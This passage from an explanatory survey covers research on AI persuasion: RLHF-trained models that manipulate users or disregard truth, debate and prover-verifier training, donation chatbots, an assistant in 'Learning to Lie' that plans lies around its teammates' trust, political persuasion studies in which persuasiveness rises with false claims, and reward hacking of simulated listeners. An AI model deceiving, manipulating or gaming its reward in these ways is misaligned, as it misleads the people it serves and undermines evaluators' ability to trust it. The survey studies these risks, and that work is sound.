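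The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done in training. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The model also often appeared willing to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. If the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its replies, it is evidence of intent in Ward's sense. But Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its answers, and the model may just have learned to justify whatever training had rewarded.

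### Whether the results hold for current models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures whether a model comes to make statements without regard for whether they are true, which is a broader category than false belief. Bullshit in this sense differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Rewarding a model for approval could well produce this disregard for truth when evaluators rarely check its claims. The paper compares models before and after RLHF on several sets of questions, including one about a marketplace, and reports that RLHF systematically increases bullshit.

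Those comparisons used Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For political questions, the paper also tested larger models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. None of these models is current in October 2026. Testing a finished commercial model also can't show what RLHF did to it, because researchers would need a copy from before RLHF for comparison.

The experiments by Wen, Williams and their colleagues are all limited to models from 2024 or earlier, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Newer models may be better at giving correct answers, which leaves less to gain from bluffing, as in the repaired reading experiment, but they may also be better at working out what an evaluator will miss. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm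 didn't increase significantly.

Some evidence comes from deployed systems. Chandna and colleagues, although sceptical of the reading experiment, say that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. The size of the effect in current leading models is unknown. Measuring it would require testing checkpoints from before and after approval training on people who don't know which is which.

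### Debate before a judge

Some researchers deliberately reward models for convincing a judge, because they think this can help the judge find the truth. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the best-known version in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers, a person decides who won, and only the winner gets the reward. A model can therefore earn the reward by exposing its opponent's false claims.

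The bicycle seller described earlier earned more by being honest than by bluffing only if buyers discovered the slipping gears more than 3/8 of the time. A rival who earns money when the buyer rejects a false claim has a reason to suggest that the buyer try changing gear on a hill. If this raises the rate of discovery from 1/10 to 1/2, the average reward for bluffing falls from 7.2 to 4, while honesty still earns 5, so training favours honesty. The rival helps only if the buyer can try the bicycle or otherwise tell which of them is right.

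Debate can also reduce a long argument to something the judge can check. Suppose one debater gives a false total for 1,024 numbers. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves, points to one that is wrong, and repeats the process with that half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. In the theory of computation, if both debaters play perfectly, this kind of argument lets a judge with limited time settle problems that would take far too long to solve directly.

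Real debaters can't play perfectly, but the original theory of debate let the honest debater take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point this out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and design forms of debate in which the honest side can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. These mathematical results don't show that a person would judge such a debate correctly.

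The 2018 proposal had tested debate only on images of handwritten digits. Two agents each revealed a few pixels to a weak image classifier, which became much more accurate than when the pixels were chosen at random. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested debate on a reading task in which only the debaters could see the passage. Training the debaters to win made the judge, itself a language model, more accurate, but training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not.

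This comparison supports the idea that an opponent matters, because both kinds of training rewarded persuasion. An opponent may rebut an invented quotation but will find it hard to answer a good quotation. However, the judge was a model, so the experiment doesn't show whether human judges would benefit too.

A judge may also respond to how an argument is put together, not just to its evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates the two in its prompts for generating debates. One plan fixes each speaker's evidence and conclusion, while another changes only the reasoning that connects them. If a judge's verdict changed between versions of the same debate, the evidence couldn't be the reason. Debate training would then reward whichever style of reasoning won, unless the opponent could expose it.

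### Provers that try to fool a verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) starts from a different problem, that training a model only to answer school mathematics questions correctly can make its solutions harder for people to follow. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded their reading model only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but its explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often said they weren't sure.

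In the proposed training, a small model, the verifier, estimates whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, earns a high reward for getting the verifier to accept a correct solution when it plays the helpful role, or a wrong one when it plays the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the process repeats.

Suppose a wrong solution contains a hidden arithmetic slip, and the verifier rates it 90 percent likely to be correct. The sneaky prover learns to produce more solutions like it. In the next round, the verifier is trained on many of these solutions, labelled as wrong, and learns to check for such slips. The helpful prover then has to make its steps easy to check, because looking tidy is no longer enough.

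The verifier became harder to fool during training. As training went on, people with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The sneaky prover had learned to mislead people even though only a small model had judged its work in training. This is better evidence for that kind of transfer than the disputed reading experiment, because here the designers deliberately rewarded convincing wrong answers and knew which answers were wrong.

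The designer needs an answer key to train the verifier and to decide which prover to reward, which limits where the method works. Answer keys exist for school mathematics, but not for many of the questions on which people most need help. The paper leaves training with few or no known answers to future work.

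## Models trained to persuade people

Debate and prover-verifier training use persuasion as a means to more accurate judgements. Other researchers have made persuading people the goal. Many of them started with appeals for charitable donations, where success is easy to measure by the amount given.

### Asking a stranger for a donation

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly chose one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips and example sentences, while listeners knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, each worker privately entered a donation amount, so a listener who had agreed out of politeness could still give nothing.

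In the 1,017 conversations, 54 percent of listeners and 42 percent of persuaders donated, and the average donation was $0.35. Every listener had a persuader, so these figures don't show how many listeners would have donated without one.

Four research assistants then labelled each of the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations. They distinguished ten strategies, seven of them appeals and three of them kinds of question, such as asking whether the listener has children. The appeals include emotion, credibility (citing the charity's record), "foot-in-the-door" (starting with a small request) and "self-modeling" (persuaders saying they will donate too). Credibility appeals were the most common, at 779 of 4,313 sentences, and tended to come early.

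A chatbot that imitates these conversations will also copy statements that were true only for the people who wrote them, such as a worker's promise to match a donation. The chatbot can't keep that promise because, unlike the worker, it isn't paid.

### Rewards for persuasive wording

*Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to improve a chatbot that had learned to imitate the charity conversations. Rewarding the chatbot for donations would have required a listener for it to practise on, and Shi and colleagues considered a realistic simulated donor as hard to build as the persuader.

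The researchers trained the model on recorded conversations between people. At each turn, the model wrote several candidate replies. The reply that the human persuader had written got the highest reward, and a candidate that used a persuasion strategy got a medium reward. Candidates that repeated an earlier sentence or contradicted the conversation, for example by thanking a listener who had refused to donate, got the lowest reward. The researchers used PPO with a KL penalty. After each turn, the conversation continued with the human's original reply, so the model never got feedback on how a listener would react to the replies it wrote.

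The finished chatbot also had a filter that removed repetitive and contradictory candidate replies, and a selector that chose among the rest. The selector was trained on ten conversations in which one expert had marked the acceptable candidates. Shi and colleagues tested four versions of the chatbot on 50 Mechanical Turk users each.

| Version | Average donation | Users who donated | Persuasiveness rating (out of 5) |
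|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | $0.33 | 50% | 2.33 |
| With filter | $0.38 | 57% | 2.73 |
| With filter and selector | $0.62 | 72% | 2.72 |
| With filter, selector and reinforcement learning | $0.53 | 61% | 2.98 |

Users rated the version with reinforcement learning as more persuasive but donated less money after talking to it. With 50 users per version, the gap between 61 and 72 percent is within the margin of error, so the training may not have reduced donations, but there is no sign that it raised them. The paper's claim of better persuasion outcomes is true of the whole system compared with imitation alone, and most of that gain came with the selector. Users also found the version with reinforcement learning slightly more repetitive, although its reward penalised repetition.

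In both printed conversations, the chatbot says things it could not truthfully say or should have checked. In one, it claims to have seen many children in developing countries who can no longer go to school. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their model produced inaccurate information. After each conversation, the researchers told users they had been talking to a chatbot.

Later work on charity chatbots used more elaborate rewards. *Empathetic Persuasion* (Samad, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) rewarded empathy as well as persuasiveness, and *PEPDS* (Mishra, Samad and colleagues, 2022) added politeness. The survey *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) lists the five parts of such a reward as persuasion, emotion, consistency of politeness strategy, coherence and lack of repetition. None of the five measures donations, so a higher reward isn't evidence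 that people gave more. The results of *Refine and Imitate* show that even users' own ratings of persuasiveness can be a poor guide to what they give.

### Influence learned from recordings

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) showed that an agent can learn to influence people from recordings in which nobody was trying to influence anyone. The experiments used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two players cook and deliver soup together. The agent could not use language, so it could influence its human partner only by moving around the kitchen and handling objects.

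The researchers used offline reinforcement learning on recordings of pairs of people. Their algorithm estimates the value of each action as the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, and it lowers its estimates for actions that are missing from the recordings. Suppose a delivery by the partner is worth 10 points, and players who find a plate beside them pick it up and deliver the soup 60 percent of the time. A plate beside the partner is then worth 6 points. In other recordings, a player puts a plate down near the partner by mistake. The algorithm also values this move at 6 points because it leads to the same situation, even if no player ever passed a plate on purpose.

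Hong and colleagues tested the agents on goals that a partner playing by the usual rules would not pursue, such as a double reward for soups made only with tomatoes. They also had the agent estimate the partner's current strategy, so that it could try to change that strategy and not just the partner's next move. An agent might block the way to the onions until the partner stopped going for them, then leave the way clear. They report that their agents steered people towards better performance, including on tasks that were not in the recordings.

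Influencing the partner helped the team in this game, but the designer chooses the reward, and the method would work the same way for a goal the partner would reject. It is less clear how well the method would work in conversation. Combining pieces of different recordings is harder there because two conversations rarely reach the same point in the same words, whereas the same few situations recur in a small kitchen.

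### An assistant that plans around its teammates' trust

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an assistant to harm the people it worked with. Twenty-five teams of three university students played 25 rounds of a trivia game in person. In each round, the students answered a question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and discussed all four answers. Each student divided influence points among the three students and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to those with correct answers.

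The assistant decided only whether to give the right answer or a wrong one. For the first ten rounds it was right 75 percent of the time. After that it tried to lower the team's score. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of whichever student had been most accurate so far.

Each lie costs the assistant some trust, which makes its later lies less effective. One version of the assistant predicted trust with a formula. After $s$ right and $f$ wrong answers, its expected trust was

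$$\frac{1 + w_s s}{2 + w_s s + w_f f}$$

before an adjustment that made each student's trust in all four players add up to one. The weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ say how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 0.75. Another lie lowers this to 0.69, and another right answer raises it to 0.77. The second version replaced the formula with a neural network fitted to how students had actually divided their points. It planned five rounds ahead and chose the answers that would lead to the lowest predicted team score.

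The 13 teams that faced the network-based attacker scored significantly less per round than teams did in the honest rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the formula-based attacker also scored less, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Students gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but too late to prevent the damage, according to Musaffar and colleagues.

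No team faced an assistant that became less accurate without planning, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from predicting trust and how much from giving more wrong answers. The network-based attacker did more harm than the formula-based one (p < 0.05), which suggests that better predictions of trust helped, though the two also had different rewards. Both attackers relied on students learning the correct answer after every round, which rarely happens outside a quiz.

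The assistant comes closer to meeting Ward's definition of deception than the charity chatbots do, because it had the right answer but gave a wrong one based on a prediction about whom the team would trust.

### Persuasion training compared with scale and prompting

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

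Researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training on open Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the listener's opinion furthest.

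| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

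The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, level with that of a much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. Information about the listener had a small effect, although Jones and Bergen had listed personalisation among the reasons why language models might be unusually persuasive.

The largest difference came from training that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed the model's general training in between, but the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the difference.

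### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to count and check 466,769 such claims, and compared samples of the results with the work of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate.

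Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The share was 12.5 points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When the newer version was prompted to argue with facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but barely affected persuasion.

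The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points and produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, 16 percent of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about 0.9 to 6.6.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary prompt to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims also did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a model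 that has to supply many facts runs out of true ones it can recall.

### Why choosing replies is not reinforcement learning

Hackenburg and colleagues describe their use of a reward model as post-training, but it was not reinforcement learning, because the reward model only picked the best of several samples and never changed the persuader's weights. Their fine-tuning was not reinforcement learning either, because it trained the persuader to imitate successful conversations.

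The distinction limits what the experiment can show. Choosing among 12 replies can make any particular reply at most 12 times as frequent. If a persuader invents a certain statistic in 1 reply out of 1,000, selection can raise that rate to at most 12 in 1,000. Reinforcement learning could keep raising the rate with each update until the statistic appeared in most replies.

A developer could use the same reward model to train a persuader with PPO, since it estimates a belief reward. The drop in accuracy under selection suggests that training would also push the model towards false claims, unless the developer penalised them. The experiment did not test how far this would go with human listeners.

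### Untrained models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with people who had strong reasons to do well. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them to persuade. The developers had presumably used reinforcement learning in general training, as is usual for chat models, but the study does not link the results to a reward for persuasion.

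The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Listeners were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The table compares each group with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

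| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' opinions (percentage points) | Models' lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against a model and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

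The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They produced 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If a developer used these listeners' opinions as a belief reward, an invented fact could be rewarded about as much as a true one.

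### From opinions to money

In the fourth experiment, the researchers again measured donations to Save the Children, this time with a control group. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

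This shows that a model can change what people do, not just their survey answers, though the stakes were small. It doesn't show that training a model to change opinions is a good substitute for training it to change behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found no correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour, and that found conversations full of information less effective at getting people to take political action. A model trained on stated opinions could therefore learn different tactics from one trained on donations.

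### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their own listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

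The effect on donations didn't measurably last. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers offered the listeners a new £1 bonus. Neither those who had talked to the model nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

A reward based on people's beliefs at the end of a conversation would therefore mostly reward changes that fade. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but this was not tested in the experiments. Participants were also paid, and it is uncertain how many people would spend 14 minutes (the median in the opinion experiments) discussing politics with a chatbot unpaid.

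### Training on the reactions of real people

These experiments provide good evidence that language models can persuade people, but much less evidence about what reinforcement learning adds. None of the language models was rewarded when real listeners donated or changed their opinions. Shi and colleagues rewarded their model for its wording, and the two large studies of political persuasion relied on prompts, imitation and selection. The agents that did learn from people's behaviour, in Overcooked and the trivia game, chose moves or answers rather than arguments.

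The expense of collecting conversations with people is one obstacle to training persuaders. The reward model for political persuasion took 56,283 conversations to train, and a persuader learning by trial and error would need new ones as its behaviour changed. A company with millions of users could collect them much more easily than a university. Simulated listeners are cheaper, but a persuader trained on them may do worse with people, as the negotiation agents of 2017 did.

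Recorded conversations could also be used to train models with offline reinforcement learning if each came with a measure of how much the listener's opinion had changed. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 study, does not allow researchers to share such transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues say this is because the conversations often contain personal data and because others could use them to train persuasion models.

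## Models trained to persuade other models

A language model can take the place of the paid listener. Researchers prompt it to play someone who doubts a claim, and ask how far it agrees before and after the persuader's message. The persuader's reward is the difference between the two answers. Nobody has to recruit participants, and the persuader can practise in thousands of conversations. The listener's weights are frozen, so its answers can't change through its own training, unlike those of the crewmates in Among Us. But a fixed listener also gives the persuader time to find whatever works on that particular model.

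Three recent systems use this set-up. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, gave their persuader predictions of the listener's objections. Cheng and You built theirs on Bayesian persuasion. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, introduced PROBE-RPO, which measures the listener's reaction after every turn.

| System | What the researchers read from the listener | When | How it becomes a reward |
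|---|---|---|---|
| ToMAP | Agreement with the claim and with its opposite | Before and after each argument and reply | The shift, as a share of the largest shift possible |
| Cheng and You | Stance on a seven-point scale | After the persuader's message | The new stance's score minus the score before persuasion |
| PROBE-RPO | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to three questions | After every turn | The change since the last turn, added to a reward for the final decision |

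### Rewarding one argument at a time

ToMAP's listener rates its agreement with the claim from 0 to 4, then rates its agreement with the opposite claim in the same way. If these ratings are $a$ and $a'$, its overall agreement is

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{a - a'}{8}$$

Suppose the listener rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3, so $S$ is 0.25. After an argument it rates both 2, and $S$ rises to 0.5. The largest possible rise was 0.75, so the persuader earns 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. An equal rise, from 0.75 to 1, would earn the full reward of 1, because Han and colleagues consider it harder to win over a listener who already mostly agrees. Asking about both claims avoids rewarding the persuader when the listener simply agrees with everything. If the listener goes from rating both claims 2 to rating both 4, $S$ stays at 0.5 and the persuader earns nothing.

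Before each argument, the persuader model writes three reasons the listener might have for disagreeing. A small separate network, trained on earlier conversations with the training listener, estimates how strongly the listener holds each one. The persuader then receives the reasons and the estimates before it writes its argument.

Han and colleagues trained persuaders with 3 billion parameters and tested them on contested claims from three collections. The table shows how much the Qwen2.5-based persuader raised the listener's agreement after three arguments, in percentage points averaged over the collections.

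| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (training listener) | Llama 3.1 8B (new listener) | Phi-4 (new listener) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

The predictions didn't help the untrained model, whose result was 8.2 points with them and 8.4 without. A persuader trained with the objections but not the estimates of their strength reached 11.9 points against the training listener, less than one trained with neither. It seems to have needed information on which objections the listener would rate as strong. Replacing the estimates with the listener's actual ratings barely improved the result, to 19.4 points.

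ToMAP also sustained its effect better in long conversations. By the tenth argument it was 10.6 points ahead of the persuader trained only with reinforcement learning, whose effect had levelled off and even declined. Late in its training, that persuader had repeated itself more and more.

### Small gains and very different listeners

Cheng and You took claims from four collections of debates and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to change a larger Llama model's stance on them. A move from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale earns a reward of 2. They then tested the persuader on two listeners not used in training. The figures below are average changes in stance over three rounds of conversation, and "trained" refers to the version trained with PPO.

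| Listener | Untrained 3B persuader | Trained 3B persuader | DeepSeek-R1, not trained for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (training listener) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

The training raised the average against all three listeners. The largest gain, 0.33 points, came against Mistral, which was not used in the training. Cheng and You take this to mean that the persuader did not merely learn to exploit its training partner. But the choice of listener matters more than the training. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama, although DeepSeek-R1 is about two hundred times the size of the 3B model.

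Mistral also doesn't behave much like the theory's rational listener. A single message from the untrained model moved its stance by 1.21 points on average. By the rule about averages, a Bayesian listener should not shift on average if it knows that the persuader argues for every claim it is given. The rule doesn't apply exactly, because a stance isn't a probability, but a shift this large suggests that Mistral discounts messages little for the persuader's motive.

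### Reading "yes" and "no" after every turn

To make the listener more demanding, Liu and colleagues gave it a hidden profile of its reasons for resisting in their simulation, PersuArena. In one scenario, the persuader plays a hospital's chief medical officer who wants the head of critical care to give up the sepsis protocol he helped develop. The persuader doesn't know that the head of critical care distrusts administrators, or that he fears a change would reopen the review of two past complications.

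The listener ends the conversation by accepting, accepting on one condition, rejecting or breaking off without a decision. Rewarding only this result would leave the persuader with little idea of which turn had helped. After each of the listener's replies, the program therefore copies the conversation and asks the listener three questions in the copy. They concern whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener has become more open to the proposal. The program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, then discards the copy, so the questions don't influence the rest of the conversation. Each question has the score

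$$s = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$$

and the persuader earns half the change in this score since the previous turn, averaged over the three questions.

Suppose the bicycle's buyer is asked the third question. Before the seller's message, the probability of "yes" is 0.6 and of "no" 0.4, so the score is 0.2. After the message, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is 0.6. The reward for this question is (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2. If the other two scores stayed the same, the reward for the whole turn would be a third of that, about 0.07.

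The rewards for all the turns add up to half the difference between the last average score and the first, so the persuader can't get more reward by prolonging the conversation or by losing progress and regaining it. Each turn also gets credit for later changes in the score, so a question that doesn't change the score itself can be reinforced if it prepares a later argument. ToMAP, by contrast, rewards each argument only for its immediate effect.

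Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on 120 new scenarios.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE-RPO | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Trained without the per-turn rewards | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on the per-turn rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
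| The same Qwen model before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |

The version without per-turn rewards was the strongest of the three partial versions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best model without persuasion training. PROBE-RPO gained mainly by getting decisions from listeners who would otherwise have stayed undecided, but it was rejected slightly more often than most of the others.

The per-turn rewards also gave GRPO more training signal. A group provides no signal when all its conversations earn the same reward, which happened in 21 percent of groups without per-turn rewards. With them, only 10 percent of groups had identical final results, and the per-turn rewards still distinguished between the conversations in most of those.

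The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each version by its score on the same 120 scenarios they used for the reported results, which inflates all the reported scores. The version without per-turn rewards also improved from 21.7 to 35.8 percent between the two checkpoints they tested, so a later checkpoint might have narrowed the gap.

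### What the probabilities measure

Liu and colleagues describe the scores as the listener's inner belief. The program measures how likely the model is to answer "yes" when asked, in character, to reflect on the conversation. This is still a stated belief, meaning the answer a model gives to a question, although the probability also shows how firmly the model would give it.

In practice it adds little. In 83 percent of readings the score was above 0.95 or below −0.95, so gradual changes like the one in the bicycle example are unusual, and most of the reward comes from a few sudden flips. In one printed conversation, a lab manager asks a senior scientist to have a result replicated before publishing it, and two of the five turns account for 96 percent of the changes in score.

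The scores predict what the listener decides. When one conversation ended in full acceptance and another didn't, the first has the higher total reward from the questions 88 percent of the time. When the other ended in conditional acceptance, the figure is only 62 percent, not far above chance. The same model, with the same profile, gives both the answers and the decision, so their agreement shows that the model is fairly consistent but not that it has beliefs.

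A persuader can also raise the scores without getting a decision. In the scenario with the lab manager, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the scientist's scores to the maximum by the sixth turn, but the scientist then kept promising to review the plan, and the conversation ended without a decision. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the per-turn rewards, the best resulting persuader raised the scores as much as PROBE-RPO did but won full acceptance in only 30 percent of scenarios. Asking open questions about the listener's worries raised the scores most but had no significant effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what by when raised acceptance most, though it raised the scores least.

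Another weakness is that "yes" favours the persuader in all three questions, so a persuader that made the listener more inclined to say "yes" to anything would be rewarded. ToMAP's pair of opposite claims prevents this, but PROBE-RPO has no equivalent. Liu and colleagues mention adding a question on which "yes" would count against the persuader, such as whether the listener feels pressured, but they did not use one. A changed answer may also depend on how the question is worded. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, found that models arguing for false claims succeeded less often when the listener's question was rephrased.

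### Learning the simulator instead of persuasion

The policy gradient reinforces whatever persuades the simulated listener, including tactics that work because of quirks in the simulation. PersuArena's listener follows written rules under which it accepts once the persuader has made a concrete request and resolved every important concern. A specific plan satisfies these rules well, and the reward does not depend on whether the persuader could carry it out. In one example, a lab manager persuades a scientist by offering a 30-day procedure with no forms or committees. A real scientist might ask who had agreed to that. Rewards based on a listener's beliefs generally leave room for the persuader to make things up in this way.

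Liu and colleagues closed one obvious loophole by preventing the persuader from forging the listener's acceptance. The listener announces its decision with a fixed phrase, and the program deletes this phrase whenever the persuader writes it.

About 80 percent of the persuader's opening messages ask about the listener's concerns, and it moves on to plans and requests for a commitment later. The prompt that Liu and colleagues printed tells every persuader to ask about concerns before arguing and to build a case before making the request, so training seems to have taught the model to follow this advice better. They say, however, that the model acquired the pattern purely through reinforcement learning, without explicit instructions about the phases of a conversation.

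The usual check for this kind of overfitting is to test the persuader on new listeners. On 60 of the scenarios, PROBE-RPO won full acceptance from its training listener 52 percent of the time, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 75 percent and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45 percent. The best prompted persuader reached 23, 38 and 28 percent. At least some of what the model learned therefore works on listeners from other developers. But when GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the persuader against Claude Haiku 4.5, it won at least conditional acceptance as often as PROBE-RPO did, in 77 percent of scenarios. The trained model's advantage there was in turning conditional acceptances into full ones.

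If a persuader also succeeds with a second model, it isn't relying on a trick that depends on the first model's weights, but the two models may share a weakness. They learned from similar text, and in PersuArena they receive the same rules for when to accept. A persuader that had learned to satisfy those rules would do well against every model that followed them.

Transfer does not always succeed. In Han and colleagues' first results table, the source of the figures above, reinforcement learning alone improved the Qwen persuader against two listeners but lowered its score against Phi-4 from 21.5 points to 16.2. A second persuader, based on Llama 3.2, improved against all three with the same training. Different models can also behave quite differently when given the same listener profile. PROBE-RPO won full acceptance from listeners with mixed feelings about the proposal in 13 percent of cases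 when the model it had trained against played them, and in 63 percent when GPT-5.6 Luna did.

### How closely simulated listeners resemble people

Han and colleagues had experts read 100 finished conversations and guess the listener's final opinion on the five-point scale. The guesses matched the listener's own rating 78 percent of the time. Cheng and You had 45 people recruited online read 149 conversations and judge the listener's changes of stance, which they generally found reasonable in direction and size. These checks show that the listener's ratings fit its messages and that its reactions look plausible, but not whether the same arguments would have changed the readers' own opinions.

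Success rates depend heavily on how researchers construct the listener. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) wrote 1,000 characters with past experiences that explain their opinions. Two characters might both find camping exhausting, one because a tent once leaked and the other because she did all the shopping, driving and cooking. Offering a better tent would address only the first objection. With DeepSeek playing the listener, a prompting method adapted from Cheng and You's work persuaded these characters 37 percent of the time, compared with 89 to 100 percent on three older benchmarks.

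Part of that gap comes from stricter scoring, since Zhuang and colleagues count only acceptance with no unmet condition. A listener that is harder to persuade also isn't necessarily more realistic. But they also found that simulated people often make up their own past. On one older benchmark, the character's description supported only 35 percent of the listener's statements about itself, compared with 85 percent for the new characters. A persuader trained on the older kind of listener learns to answer objections that the listener model made up.

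Another approach is to specify how the listener changes its mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took formulas that psychologists and economists use to describe people's departures from Bayes' rule. One of them, Grether's model, weights prior beliefs and new evidence separately:

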